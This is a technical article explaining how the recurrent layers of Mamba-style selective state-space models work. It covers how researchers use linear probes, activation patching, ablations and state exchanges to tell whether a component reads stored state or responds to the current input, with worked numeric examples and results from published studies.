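# Working Out What the Components of Selective State-Space Models Compute, Using Probes and Patching

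## The selective state-space layer, probes and patching

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Most such models are Transformers, which use attention to compare the current token with every earlier one, so the record they use grows with the text. Selective state-space models use a record of fixed size. Each layer has a recurrent state, a block of numbers that it carries from one token to the next and updates at every step. The models are called selective because the current input determines how much the layer writes to the state, keeps in it and reads from it. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the best-known family of these models.

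Interpretability researchers study what the components of trained networks compute. A component is any part they can single out, such as a layer or a smaller unit inside one. For a selective state-space model, an early question is whether a component passes on information held in the state or responds to the latest input.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) gave a Mamba model with 370 million parameters prompts in which three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office. Lauren and Isaac then give a necklace to somebody, and the prompt breaks off at "to". The right continuation is "Lucas". Suppose that some component becomes strongly active at that last "to" and makes a name more likely. It could be a state readout, which retrieves the name "Lucas" that the model stored in its recurrent state many tokens earlier. It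 could also be an input-pattern detector, which responds to "gave a necklace to" because a name usually follows such a phrase, and which would respond the same way whoever had gone to the office. The component's activity on this one sentence might look identical in either case.

### One token's path through a layer

The 370-million-parameter model has 48 layers of the same design. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. A deep layer therefore receives a vector to which earlier layers have already added information from previous tokens, so its "current input" seldom contains information about the current token alone.

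In Mamba-1, the original version, a layer normalises this vector and then multiplies it by two learned matrices. In Gu and Dao's models, each product has twice as many numbers as the residual stream. One product feeds the recurrent state, and each of its numbers is a channel with its own small state. The other becomes the output gate, which is used only at the end of the layer.

The short convolution then replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of its values at the current position and, usually, the three positions before it. Next, a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero. The result is x_t, the input to the recurrence at position t. It already mixes neighbouring tokens, so a layer can detect a two-word phrase without using its state.

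From x_t the layer computes a step size Δ, a write map B and a read map C, and then it updates and reads the state:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

For a single channel the symbols mean the following.

- x_t is the channel's input, one number, and y_t is its output, also one number.
- h_t is the channel's recurrent state after token t. It consists of N numbers, typically 16 in Mamba-1. The state that the previous token left behind is h_{t−1}.
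- Δ_t is the step size. The layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs of all its channels, adds a constant and applies the function log(1 + e^z), which keeps the result above zero.
- A consists of N negative numbers that training fixes. With A negative and Δ_t positive, exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1, and it is the fraction of each entry of the old state that survives the token.
- B_t consists of N numbers that spread the input over the entries of the state. C_t consists of N numbers that weight those entries and add them up into one output. Both depend on the current input, and all channels of the layer share them.
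- D is one fixed number per channel. It carries the input straight to the output, around the state.

The layer then passes the output gate through SiLU as well and multiplies y_t by the result. A final matrix brings the channels back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds its output to the stream. In Mamba-1, the layer computes the output gate from the current position only, without any convolution. The gate can suppress or amplify a channel at a particular token regardless of what the state contains.

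Putting the first equation into the second splits the output of the recurrence into three terms:

y_t = C_t exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + C_t Δ_t B_t x_t + D x_t

Only the first term depends on the state from before the current token; the other two would be the same if that state were empty. So the question about components has an exact counterpart in the algebra, but the terms don't fully separate the earlier state from the current input, because C_t and Δ_t in the first term also depend on that input. A layer can therefore hold a fact for five hundred tokens and output it only when a particular word arrives.

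### A worked example with one number

In this example, a channel's state is a single number that starts at zero, and A = −1, B = 1, C = 1 and D = 0 at every token. The step sizes are convenient values, whereas a trained layer would compute them.

| Token | Input x | Step size Δ | Fraction of old state kept, exp(−Δ) | Amount written, Δx | New state h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 4 | 4.00 |
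| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 3.97 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.990 | −0.01 | 3.92 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.050 | −3 | −2.80 |

Token 1 writes a 4 into the empty state. Tokens 2 and 3 have tiny step sizes and barely change the state, which is still at 98% of the value token 1 left. Token 4 has the same input as token 3 in this channel but a much larger step size. It keeps a twentieth of the old state, about 0.2 of the original 4, and writes −3, which makes the state negative. The two tokens can have different step sizes because the step size depends on all the channels together.

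Gu and Dao connect this behaviour with the gates of older recurrent networks. For a one-number state with A = −1 and B = 1, they prove that the update is h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t, where g_t = 1 − exp(−Δ_t) lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 lets the model skip a filler such as "um", and a gate near 1 lets it wipe the state at the border between two unrelated documents. The table uses Δx instead of gx because the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 weights the input by Δ, although the formula in the Mamba-1 paper gives g, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3*. The two weights are nearly equal at Δ = 0.01, but at Δ = 3 the code adds three times the input to the state, while the published formula would add 0.95 of it.

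If the read map C were 0 at token 3, the channel's output there would be zero, even though its state would still hold 3.92. The state can therefore hold information that contributes nothing to what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token.

### Channels, heads and later versions

In Mamba-1, every channel has its own step size. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128 channels, and computes one step size per head. A layer with 2,048 channels has 2,048 step sizes in Mamba-1 and 32 in Mamba-2 with 64-channel heads. Changing one step size in that Mamba-2 layer affects 64 channels at once, which makes it harder to tell which channels mattered.

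Mamba-2 simplifies A too. In Mamba-1, the entries of a channel's state can fade at different rates. Gu and Dao's default starts training with A = −1, −2, −3 and so on. With 16 entries, a step size of 0.1 then keeps 90% of the slowest-fading entry and 20% of the fastest. A Mamba-2 head has one value of A, so its whole state fades at one rate. This restriction makes Dao and Gu's core computation two to eight times faster than Mamba-1's and allows a much larger state.

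Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also order their operations differently. Mamba-1 computes Δ, B and C from the channels after the short convolution, while Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 computes them directly from the layer's input, in parallel with x. Lahoti and colleagues note that models with a short convolution often apply it to B and C as well, so "before the convolution" and "after the convolution" can refer to different places in different models. Mamba-2 also has an extra normalisation step just before the last matrix.

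Mamba-3, from Lahoti and colleagues, uses the previous token's input as well as the current one in each update. It also rotates the state, which helps it track properties such as whether a count is odd or even, and omits the short convolution. Hybrid models interleave recurrent layers with attention layers, with one attention layer for every five recurrent layers in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. The attention layers give a hybrid a second route to earlier tokens that bypasses the recurrent state.

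### Probes, patches and ablations

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a fixed model's internal activations to predict some property of the text. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, gave models a list of 35 key–value pairs and asked for the value of one key. The pair with that key stood at one of 11 positions in the list. They took a given layer's vector v at the last token of the prompt and trained a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wv + b), a set of 11 probabilities, picked out the right position. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. If a probe does much better, the position is decodable from v, meaning that a linear rule can recover it.

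Researchers can fit the same kind of classifier to the recurrent state. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) flattened a layer's state into one vector and trained a probe to recover a person's profession from it. They switched from phone numbers to a set of 20 professions for this experiment because a classifier needs a fixed list of answers. A good score would not rule out the case of the zero read map, where the state contains the profession but the model doesn't use it.

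Activation patching tests whether a model uses information by changing something inside the model and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on another input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" gives "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved Eiffel Tower activation. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't move, other activations carried the difference, either alone or together with the patched one. For example,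 a copy of "Colosseum" at another position could keep the answer at "Rome".

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched selective state-space layers at several points, replacing layer inputs, single slots of the short convolution, the recurrent state after a chosen token, and layer outputs. These patches affect different parts of the computation. At token t, overwriting h_{t−1} alters only the first term of the three-term equation. Overwriting the layer's input alters x_t, and through it Δ_t, B_t and C_t, so all three terms can change.

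Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the model needs it. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the value from a different prompt, which is the same operation as patching but used for a different purpose. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso warn that zeros and averages can push the model into states that never occur in normal operation, and the resulting damage is easy to mistake for evidence that the component did something specific. They still used zero ablation on the task with the three friends, removing the output of one layer at a time, and found that layers 0 and 39 were the ones the model needed.

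### Measuring the outcome

Every patch or ablation needs a number for "the output changed", and the choice affects what an experiment can detect.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the right answer. It is easy to read but coarse, because it changes only when the right answer overtakes a wrong one or falls behind it. Answer probability is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and it changes gradually. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso report about 96% accuracy for their model on the friends task. In the layer-removal experiment, the intact model's answer probability is 83%. That figure needs careful interpretation because they computed it over four candidate names, not the whole vocabulary.

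The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one, where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes the right answer about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one. In patching experiments, researchers often rescale the difference so that 1 matches the model's behaviour on the original prompt and 0 matches its behaviour on the altered one. For example, if the difference is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the altered prompt and 2 after a patch, the patched model is 6 of the 8 units above the altered level, and the normalised logit difference is 0.75. Accuracy would be the same as on the original prompt, because the right answer is still ahead. Normalised values can also fall below 0 or above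 1.

Loss measures how well a model predicts running text. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If the average loss rises by 0.1 nats, the model's probability for the correct token has fallen by about 10% in the typical (geometric-mean) case. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. Dao and Gu found that including 6 attention layers in a 48-layer Mamba-2 model lowered its perplexity from 8.60 to 8.26, a drop in loss of 0.04 nats. That is a noticeable improvement by the standards of this measure, and it comes from a change to the architecture. A component that only occasionally helps to recall a name may change the average by far less and still be indispensable in the sentences where the name is needed.

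## What separates reading stored state from detecting an input pattern

A component that becomes active at "to" in the necklace sentence could be a state readout or an input-pattern detector, and that sentence alone isn't enough to distinguish them. If the layer received the same last words but its state held a different set of friends, a readout's output should change and a detector's should not. If the last words changed but the state stayed the same, a detector's output should change. To make these predictions precise, it helps to write out everything that a channel's output contains.

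### The output as a sum over tokens

At each token, the update rule fades everything already in the state and adds one new write. Starting from an empty state and applying the rule t times gives one contribution per token, plus the direct path around the state:

y_t = w_{t,1} x_1 + w_{t,2} x_2 + … + w_{t,t} x_t + D x_t

w_{t,j} = C_t exp((Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_t) A) Δ_j B_j

In the weight w_{t,j}, the factor Δ_j B_j scales token j's input as it is written to the state. The exponential is the fraction of that write that remains at token t, and C_t scales what remains when it is read out. If a channel has several state entries, the weight is the sum of these products over the entries. When j = t, the write has not decayed, so the exponential is 1 and the weight is C_t Δ_t B_t. The contributions of tokens 1 to t − 1 therefore come from the old state, while w_{t,t} x_t and D x_t come from the current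 input.

In the earlier four-token example, where the output equals the state, token 1 contributes 3.92 to the output at token 3. Tokens 2 and 3 contribute about 0.01 and −0.01, so almost all of that output comes from earlier tokens.

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same sum to work out what accurate retrieval requires. If the read map at token t equals Δ_s B_s, the scaled write map of some earlier token s, the output contains x_s, scaled by the fraction that survived, plus an error from every other token whose write map overlaps with that of s. The error disappears if all the write maps are at right angles to one another, but a state of fixed size has room for only a limited number of such directions, so in a long text the error grows unless the layer forgets.

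In layer 38 of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, Chen and colleagues found that three of the first eight heads still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's write after about 8,000 tokens. That write stays in these heads' state at thousands of positions, whether or not the read map retrieves it at any of those positions.

A read map usually picks out one token because the current input matches something stored. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reverse-engineers models trained to recall the value that followed a given key. It finds that the layer compares the query with the key one position before each value, then outputs the value whose key matches. The short convolution makes this possible by shifting keys forward one token while leaving values in place, so that a key and its value enter the state together. Even a textbook readout therefore involves some pattern detection,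 because the layer has to recognise the query before it can retrieve anything.

### Hidden attention and token contributions

The weights w_{t,j} form a triangular table, with a row for each token that reads and a column for each token it reads from. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, called this table hidden attention because it plays the same role as a Transformer's attention map. C_t corresponds to the query, Δ_j B_j to the key and x_j to the value. Unlike ordinary attention weights, the weights w_{t,j} can be negative and need not add up to 1, and each one depends on the step sizes of all the tokens in between. Mamba also has far more maps than a Transformer, because every channel has its own. The 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, with 48 layers of 2,048 channels, produces 98,304 maps for a single prompt.

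Ali and colleagues plotted attention maps from a Mamba model and a Transformer of similar size and found them alike, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers. They also tested whether the maps identify inputs that matter, mainly using image classifiers. When they masked pixels from most to least relevant according to the raw hidden attention, Mamba's accuracy averaged 17.3% over the test, compared with 34.0% in the opposite order. So the maps carry information about which inputs the model relies on. But masking a pixel changes the input to every layer at once, so the result is weak evidence about any single weight in any single layer.

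These maps run from x_j to y_t, which leaves out the short convolution before the recurrence and the output gate after it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes both in the matrix. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) split the layer's output at token i into one vector for each token j. They separate the convolution's sum into each token's contribution, apply the SiLU nonlinearity to each part, and send each result through the weights w and the direct path D. Then they multiply by the output gate at token i and apply the layer's final matrix. The length of the resulting vector can serve as token j's score.

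The SiLU step is an approximation, because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 1 and −1 to the convolution, the true result is SiLU(0) = 0, but the separate SiLUs add up to 0.46. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso measured an average error of 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. They eliminated the error by continuing to train the model without this nonlinearity, which barely changed its translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on the COMET scale), but the exact decomposition applies only to the retrained model.

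In a copying test, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the source of each copied token was known in advance. For Mamba-2, hidden attention identified the sources with an average precision of 0.49, where 1 is perfect, and LATIM's vector lengths reached 0.86. For Mamba-1, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.36 to 0.41. The known sources come from the task, not from interventions on the model, so they show where a successful copy should get its information.

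### Why a large weight is not yet an effect

A weight describes how a layer combined its inputs on one run. If every prompt starts with the same token and a channel keeps a large contribution from it, hidden attention will show a strong link to the distant past, and LATIM may too. But that contribution is the same in every prompt, so replacing one prompt's history with another's would leave the output unchanged. Contributions from several tokens can also cancel out. Even when the layer's output does vary with history, later layers may not use that variation, or may receive the same information by another route.

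Researchers studying Transformers reached the same conclusion in 2019. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews their finding that the attention heads with the highest average weights were not always the most important for the task. Heads that attended strongly to the neighbouring token were among the least important when researchers ablated them.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen hidden-attention weights to zero to test their causal effect. On 672 factual prompts, such as one asking who owns Beats Music, they blocked connections to the last token across nine consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the connection from the subject ("Beats Music") in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

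In Mamba-1, Endy and colleagues also blocked the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers, which removes w_{t,t} x_t and keeps the old state's contribution. The probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They call this surprising and don't explain it. The current token's contribution can evidently lower the probability of the correct answer, and this can't be seen from the size of its weight.

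They also grouped channels by how fast A makes them fade. Blocking the subject's connection in only the slowest-fading third had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest-fading third did almost nothing. We would expect this if the slow channels carry the subject to the end of the sentence. But a knockout has the same risk as any zero ablation, and it doesn't show what information the connection carried. Endy and colleagues add that the method can't explain what the output gate or the convolution does.

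### Exchanging the state and the input

A more direct test replaces the old state with another real one. A researcher runs two prompts and saves the layer's state just before token t in each. Then the researcher reruns the first prompt with the second prompt's h_{t−1} in place of its own. The layer's input at token t stays as it was, and so do the earlier values that its short convolution still holds. If h′_{t−1} is the replacement, the algebra gives the result for a single channel exactly:

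change in y_t = C_t exp(Δ_t A) (h′_{t−1} − h_{t−1})

The current input determines everything outside the last bracket, so for a given input the response is proportional to the difference between the two states, weighted by the read map. If the states differ in the fact of interest, such as which friend is missing from the second sentence, and the output doesn't change, the channel is not reading that fact at this token.

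The reverse exchange keeps h_{t−1} and takes the input and the convolution's earlier values from the second prompt. Every term of the output and the output gate can then change. In either exchange, the component's output shows whether it responded, and running the rest of the model shows whether the response affected the answer. How informative the result is depends on the prompts and the measure. In the table, the donor is the prompt that supplies the replacement.

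| Component | Exchange the old state, hold the input | Exchange the input, hold the old state | Does one effect depend on the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure state readout | Output follows the donor's history | No change | No |
| Input-pattern detector | No change | Output follows the donor's input | No |
| Mixture that adds the two | Same change whatever the input | Same change whatever the state | No |
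| Mixture that multiplies the two | Change for some inputs only, or of different sizes | Change that depends on the state | Yes |

Since C_t and Δ_t depend on the input, a trained component will seldom match the first row exactly. Based on the equations, we would expect a selective model to match the last row.

The state to exchange is the one from before token t, because h_t also contains the current token's write, which could make an input-pattern detector look like a readout. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tried to recover intermediate concepts from the state both before and after the update. The choice made little difference on five of their six groups of tasks. It mattered for typo correction, because there the token at which they read the state also writes the correction into it.

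An exchange can also cover only part of the past. Since the state is a sum of faded writes, Chen and colleagues can compute the state that the last r tokens alone would have produced. They fade the state from r tokens ago by the appropriate amount and subtract it from the current state. They use this to give a model a sliding window of memory. A researcher could use the same subtraction to replace what a layer wrote more than, say, 50 tokens ago and keep its more recent writes.

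Later architectures complicate the procedure. Mamba-2's extra normalisation step rescales channels together, so exchanging one channel's state can slightly alter what other channels add to the residual stream. It is safer to measure y_t before that step if the question concerns a single channel. Mamba-3 has a further complication, because Lahoti and colleagues give its update an extra term:

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + β_t B_{t−1} x_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t

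Here α_t, β_t and γ_t are numbers that the current token determines. The previous token affects the update through both h_{t−1} and the middle term, so exchanging only h_{t−1} leaves its effect through the middle term unchanged. The test has to treat the middle term as part of the nearby inputs, holding it fixed when exchanging the state and exchanging it with those inputs in the reverse case. Mamba-3's efficient implementation stores the state in coordinates that accumulate the rotations of all earlier tokens, so the researcher must convert a state from another prompt to the current prompt's coordinates before inserting it.

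### A two-by-two example

The following numbers are invented. A component's output is

y = c(cue) s(history) + 0.5

The cue is a phrase in the nearby input, such as "gave a necklace to", and c is 2 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The history is one of two facts that the state can hold, with s = 1 for one and s = −1 for the other. In the layer, c stands for C_t exp(Δ_t A), s for the old state, and 0.5 for the current token's contribution. For simplicity, this contribution is the same with and without the cue.

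| | History A (s = 1) | History B (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present (c = 2) | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cue absent (c = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exchanging the state moves the output by 4 when the cue is present and has no effect when the cue is absent. The component is therefore a readout that a detector switches on. Showing this requires testing all four combinations of cue and state. A researcher who tested only prompts without the cue would conclude that the component ignores the state, and one who tested only prompts with the cue would mistake it for an ordinary readout.

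Averages can hide the switch too. If the two histories are equally common, the mean output is 0.5 both with and without the cue. Removing the cue lowers the output by 2 under history A and raises it by 2 under history B, so its average effect is zero. Comparing the effect of history with the cue and without it reveals the interaction, because the effect is 4 with the cue and 0 without it. If the two influences simply added, the effect of history would be the same in both cases.

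A linear probe on this single output also does poorly, because it can only set one threshold and predict "cue present" on one side of it. If the four cases are equally common, its best possible accuracy is 75%. For example, the rule "present if y is above 1" classifies 2.5 and both values of 0.5 correctly but gets −1.5 wrong. The probe does poorly even though the cue determines whether the history has any effect. A rule with two thresholds, one on each side of 0.5, would identify the cue every time.

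The best threshold for telling the two histories apart also scores 75%, because both histories give the same output when the cue is absent. The probe is therefore equally accurate for the property the component reads from the state and the property that switches the reading on.

### When the current input already contains the past

A state exchange tests whether a component reads the state stored in its own layer. But a deep layer's input already carries information from earlier tokens, and Δ, B and C depend on that input too. So a component that responds only to its layer's current input could still be responding to something that appeared hundreds of tokens earlier.

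*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a clear example, using a 130-million-parameter Mamba fine-tuned on two tasks: deciding whether a count is odd or even, and tracking nested brackets of two kinds. Both tasks depend on the whole sequence so far. The patching experiment copied the output of layer 22 at the answering position from one sequence into a run on a second sequence with a different answer. Only one layer follows layer 22. The patch recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's logit on the counting task and 98.4% on the bracket task, even though all the earlier tokens still came from the second sequence.

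The last layer's state still came from the wrong sequence, and this made almost no difference. Exchanging the state there would put the layer in the detector row of the table. That would be right for the last layer, but the model as a whole still uses stored state to solve these tasks, since some earlier layer must have combined the sequence and passed on the result.

Wang and Reid's experiments show a similar overlap in a larger model. They asked Mamba-2 about the US state that contains the Space Needle, and used a decoding method that ranks the words an activation favours. "Seattle" never appears in the prompt, but at the last token it ranked first in both the recurrent state of a middle layer and the residual stream at one of the later layers. Any layer after that point in the residual stream can receive the city as part of its current input, though the ranking doesn't show that a later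 layer uses it.

A deep layer's input already carries some of the prompt's history, and this affects the reverse exchange most. If the two prompts have different histories, replacing the input also replaces some of the history, so what looks like a response to the current phrase may be a response to earlier text. Using a donor prompt with the same history but different last words avoids much of this problem. The state exchange is less affected because it holds the layer's input fixed, so it isolates what the layer's state contributes beyond what the input carries.

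A deep layer's input x_j at position j may contain information from many earlier tokens. A large hidden attention weight on the position of "Isaac" therefore does not necessarily mean that the layer retrieved the name.

### How far convolutions reach on their own

Short convolutions can carry information from earlier tokens without using the recurrent state. The output of a four-token convolution can leave the layer through D x_t or w_{t,t} x_t, pass the output gate and join the residual stream. The next layer's convolution can then reach three positions further back. After L layers, the reach is 3L + 1 tokens, including the current one. Wang and Reid's Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models have 64 layers, so their reach is 193 tokens.

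Many test prompts are much shorter than that. In the necklace sentence, the first mention of "Lucas" is 14 tokens before the final "to", if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token. Five layers of four-token convolutions could cover that distance. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that in the 370-million-parameter Mamba they studied, the oldest of the four convolution slots is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. That model would need seven layers to cover the same distance, and its 48 layers can span 97 tokens instead of 145.

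Mamba-3 has no short convolution, but the extra term in its update brings in the previous token without using the stored state h_{t−1}. Each layer extends this reach by one position, so a 24-layer Mamba-3 can draw on 25 tokens without reading stored state.

These figures are upper limits. They count the positions from which information could arrive, and a trained model may have no weights that pass a name along a chain of convolutions. Still, if changing an early word changes a component's output, that doesn't prove the component's layer read the word from its state. When the word is within reach of the convolutions, the change could have arrived through them without any stored state. Placing the word 500 tokens back rules this out in a 64-layer model, but an earlier layer could still have kept the word in its own state and passed it on through the residual stream.

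## Fitting probes and lenses, and what they find in the recurrent state

Before exchanging a state, a researcher needs some idea of which facts it contains, and usually fits a probe to find out. How the probe is set up matters a great deal. In the task with the three friends, the most obvious set-up lets a probe score perfectly on a state that has kept nothing from the first sentence.

### Choosing the label, the position and the activation

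Suppose the label is the missing friend's name. If every prompt uses Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, the answer follows by elimination from the words "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the probe can be right even if the state holds no information about who went to the office. If the prompts instead draw the friends from a pool of 20 names, those words exclude only two, and guessing among the other 18 is right 5.6% of the time.

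A probe takes one vector per prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes taking the activation at one chosen token, such as the last, or averaging the activations over many tokens. Here the natural choice is h_{t−1}, the state just before the final "to", as in a state exchange. An average over the whole prompt would include states from before the friends had been mentioned.

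A probe can be fitted to any of several activations from the same prompt. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, the residual stream has 1,024 numbers, the step sizes have 2,048, and the flattened state has 32,768. Besides their profession probe on the state, Yarden and colleagues fitted probes to Mamba-2's residual stream and step sizes to tell whether an entry was the one the prompt asked for.

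### Fitting the weights

The researcher divides the prompts into three sets: one for fitting the weights, one for choosing settings, and one used only for the final score. Near-identical prompts must go in the same set. If the same three friends appear in a training prompt and a test prompt, the probe may reproduce the answer it learned from the training prompt.

The fit then minimises

loss = −(average log-probability of the correct label) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

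The second term is a regularisation penalty that discourages the large weights a probe would need to fit chance patterns in the training prompts. The researcher picks λ on the second set. The penalty also makes the scale of the activation important, because a coordinate that barely varies between prompts needs a large weight to have any effect. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each coordinate's average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Recurrent states often need this correction because slow-fading entries accumulate many writes while fast-fading ones hold little beyond the latest, so the entries differ in scale.

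### What to compare the score with

The lowest baseline is the score from always predicting the most common label, regardless of the activation. Refitting the probe many times with the labels shuffled among the prompts shows how far above this baseline a probe can score by chance. But shuffling removes every pattern linking prompts to labels, so it can't show whether a probe has only memorised which words go with which labels.

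In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared probes' accuracy on a real task with their accuracy on a control task. They fitted probes to ELMo, an older recurrent language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn those tags by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

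| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could have memorised nearly everything. Making it smaller helped, as did a well-chosen weight penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

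Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe for part of speech, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. An untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, so a high score isn't evidence that a network learned the property in training.

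*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation actually encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. Its probe scored 74.48% on a random-tag control, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, but a representation that encodes word identity already supplies most of what the control requires.

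This objection is decisive in the friends task. The label is a name, so giving each name a random label only renames the classes, and a state that holds the name makes the control as easy as the real task. The control has to target the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a Transformer's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could predict well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the second control.

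A probe on a recurrent state may score well only because the state carries information from the nearby input. Fitting the same probe to the layer's input at the last token shows how well it can predict the label without the state. If the probe scores much higher on the state, the state probably holds something that a linear rule can't get from that input.

### Inputs of different width

That comparison is between a state of 32,768 numbers and a residual stream of 1,024. With 5,000 training prompts and a two-way label, a linear probe on the state has more inputs than examples, so it can generally fit any labelling of those prompts perfectly, even a shuffled one, which a probe on the residual stream can almost never do. The probes' test scores may therefore differ because of the widths, regardless of what the two activations contain.

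The direction of the distortion depends on the amount of data. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) found that wider representations make probes generalise worse, and predicts that narrow ones will do better when labelled examples are few and wide ones when they are plentiful. So probes on the state could do worse than probes on the residual stream with 500 prompts but better with 50,000. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports signs of overfitting even in linear probes and argues for comparing representations using the best probe for each, which may differ between them.

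An early paper on the method, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), calls a probe's measurements meaningless once the probe overfits in this way, and suggests using a random subset of the features or projecting them to fewer dimensions. *Refit the Probe* plots accuracy against the number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Giving both probes the same number of components makes the comparison fairer, but it may discard the fact of interest if the activations vary little along the direction that encodes it.

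Probing step sizes has another limitation. In Mamba-2, each step size starts as a weighted sum of the layer's normalised input, so any linear probe on those sums is equivalent to some linear probe on the input. With enough data, a linear probe on the sums can match the score of one on the input but never exceed it, even in a layer whose step sizes respond strongly to the property.

### When a probe finds nothing

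In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) ran sentences through a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba and trained a small classifier with one hidden layer to predict, from the recurrent state after the last token, whether each sentence was acceptable English. The classifier failed in all three training runs, assigning the same label to every validation sentence. In a follow-up check, a classifier trained for the full ten passes labeled all 1,043 sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Its accuracy was 69%, but its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that ignores its input, was exactly 0.

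The state vectors were also nearly parallel, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier's input was practically constant, and suggest that the slow decay and the shared write map push every sentence's state in the same direction. They did not test this explanation.

Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 state entries of each channel before fitting the classifier, which is one reason to doubt the conclusion. Averaging is equivalent to using a read map fixed at 1/16 for every entry, while the model's own read map weights the entries differently at each token. Entries of 5 and −5 have the same average as two zeros. Entries also fade at different rates, so the average mixes old writes with recent ones.

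The cosine is also weak evidence, because a large component common to all sentences produces high cosines without removing any differences. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Subtracting the average state would remove the common component, but Wagh and Singh's classifier begins with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each vector and leaves the common pattern in place.

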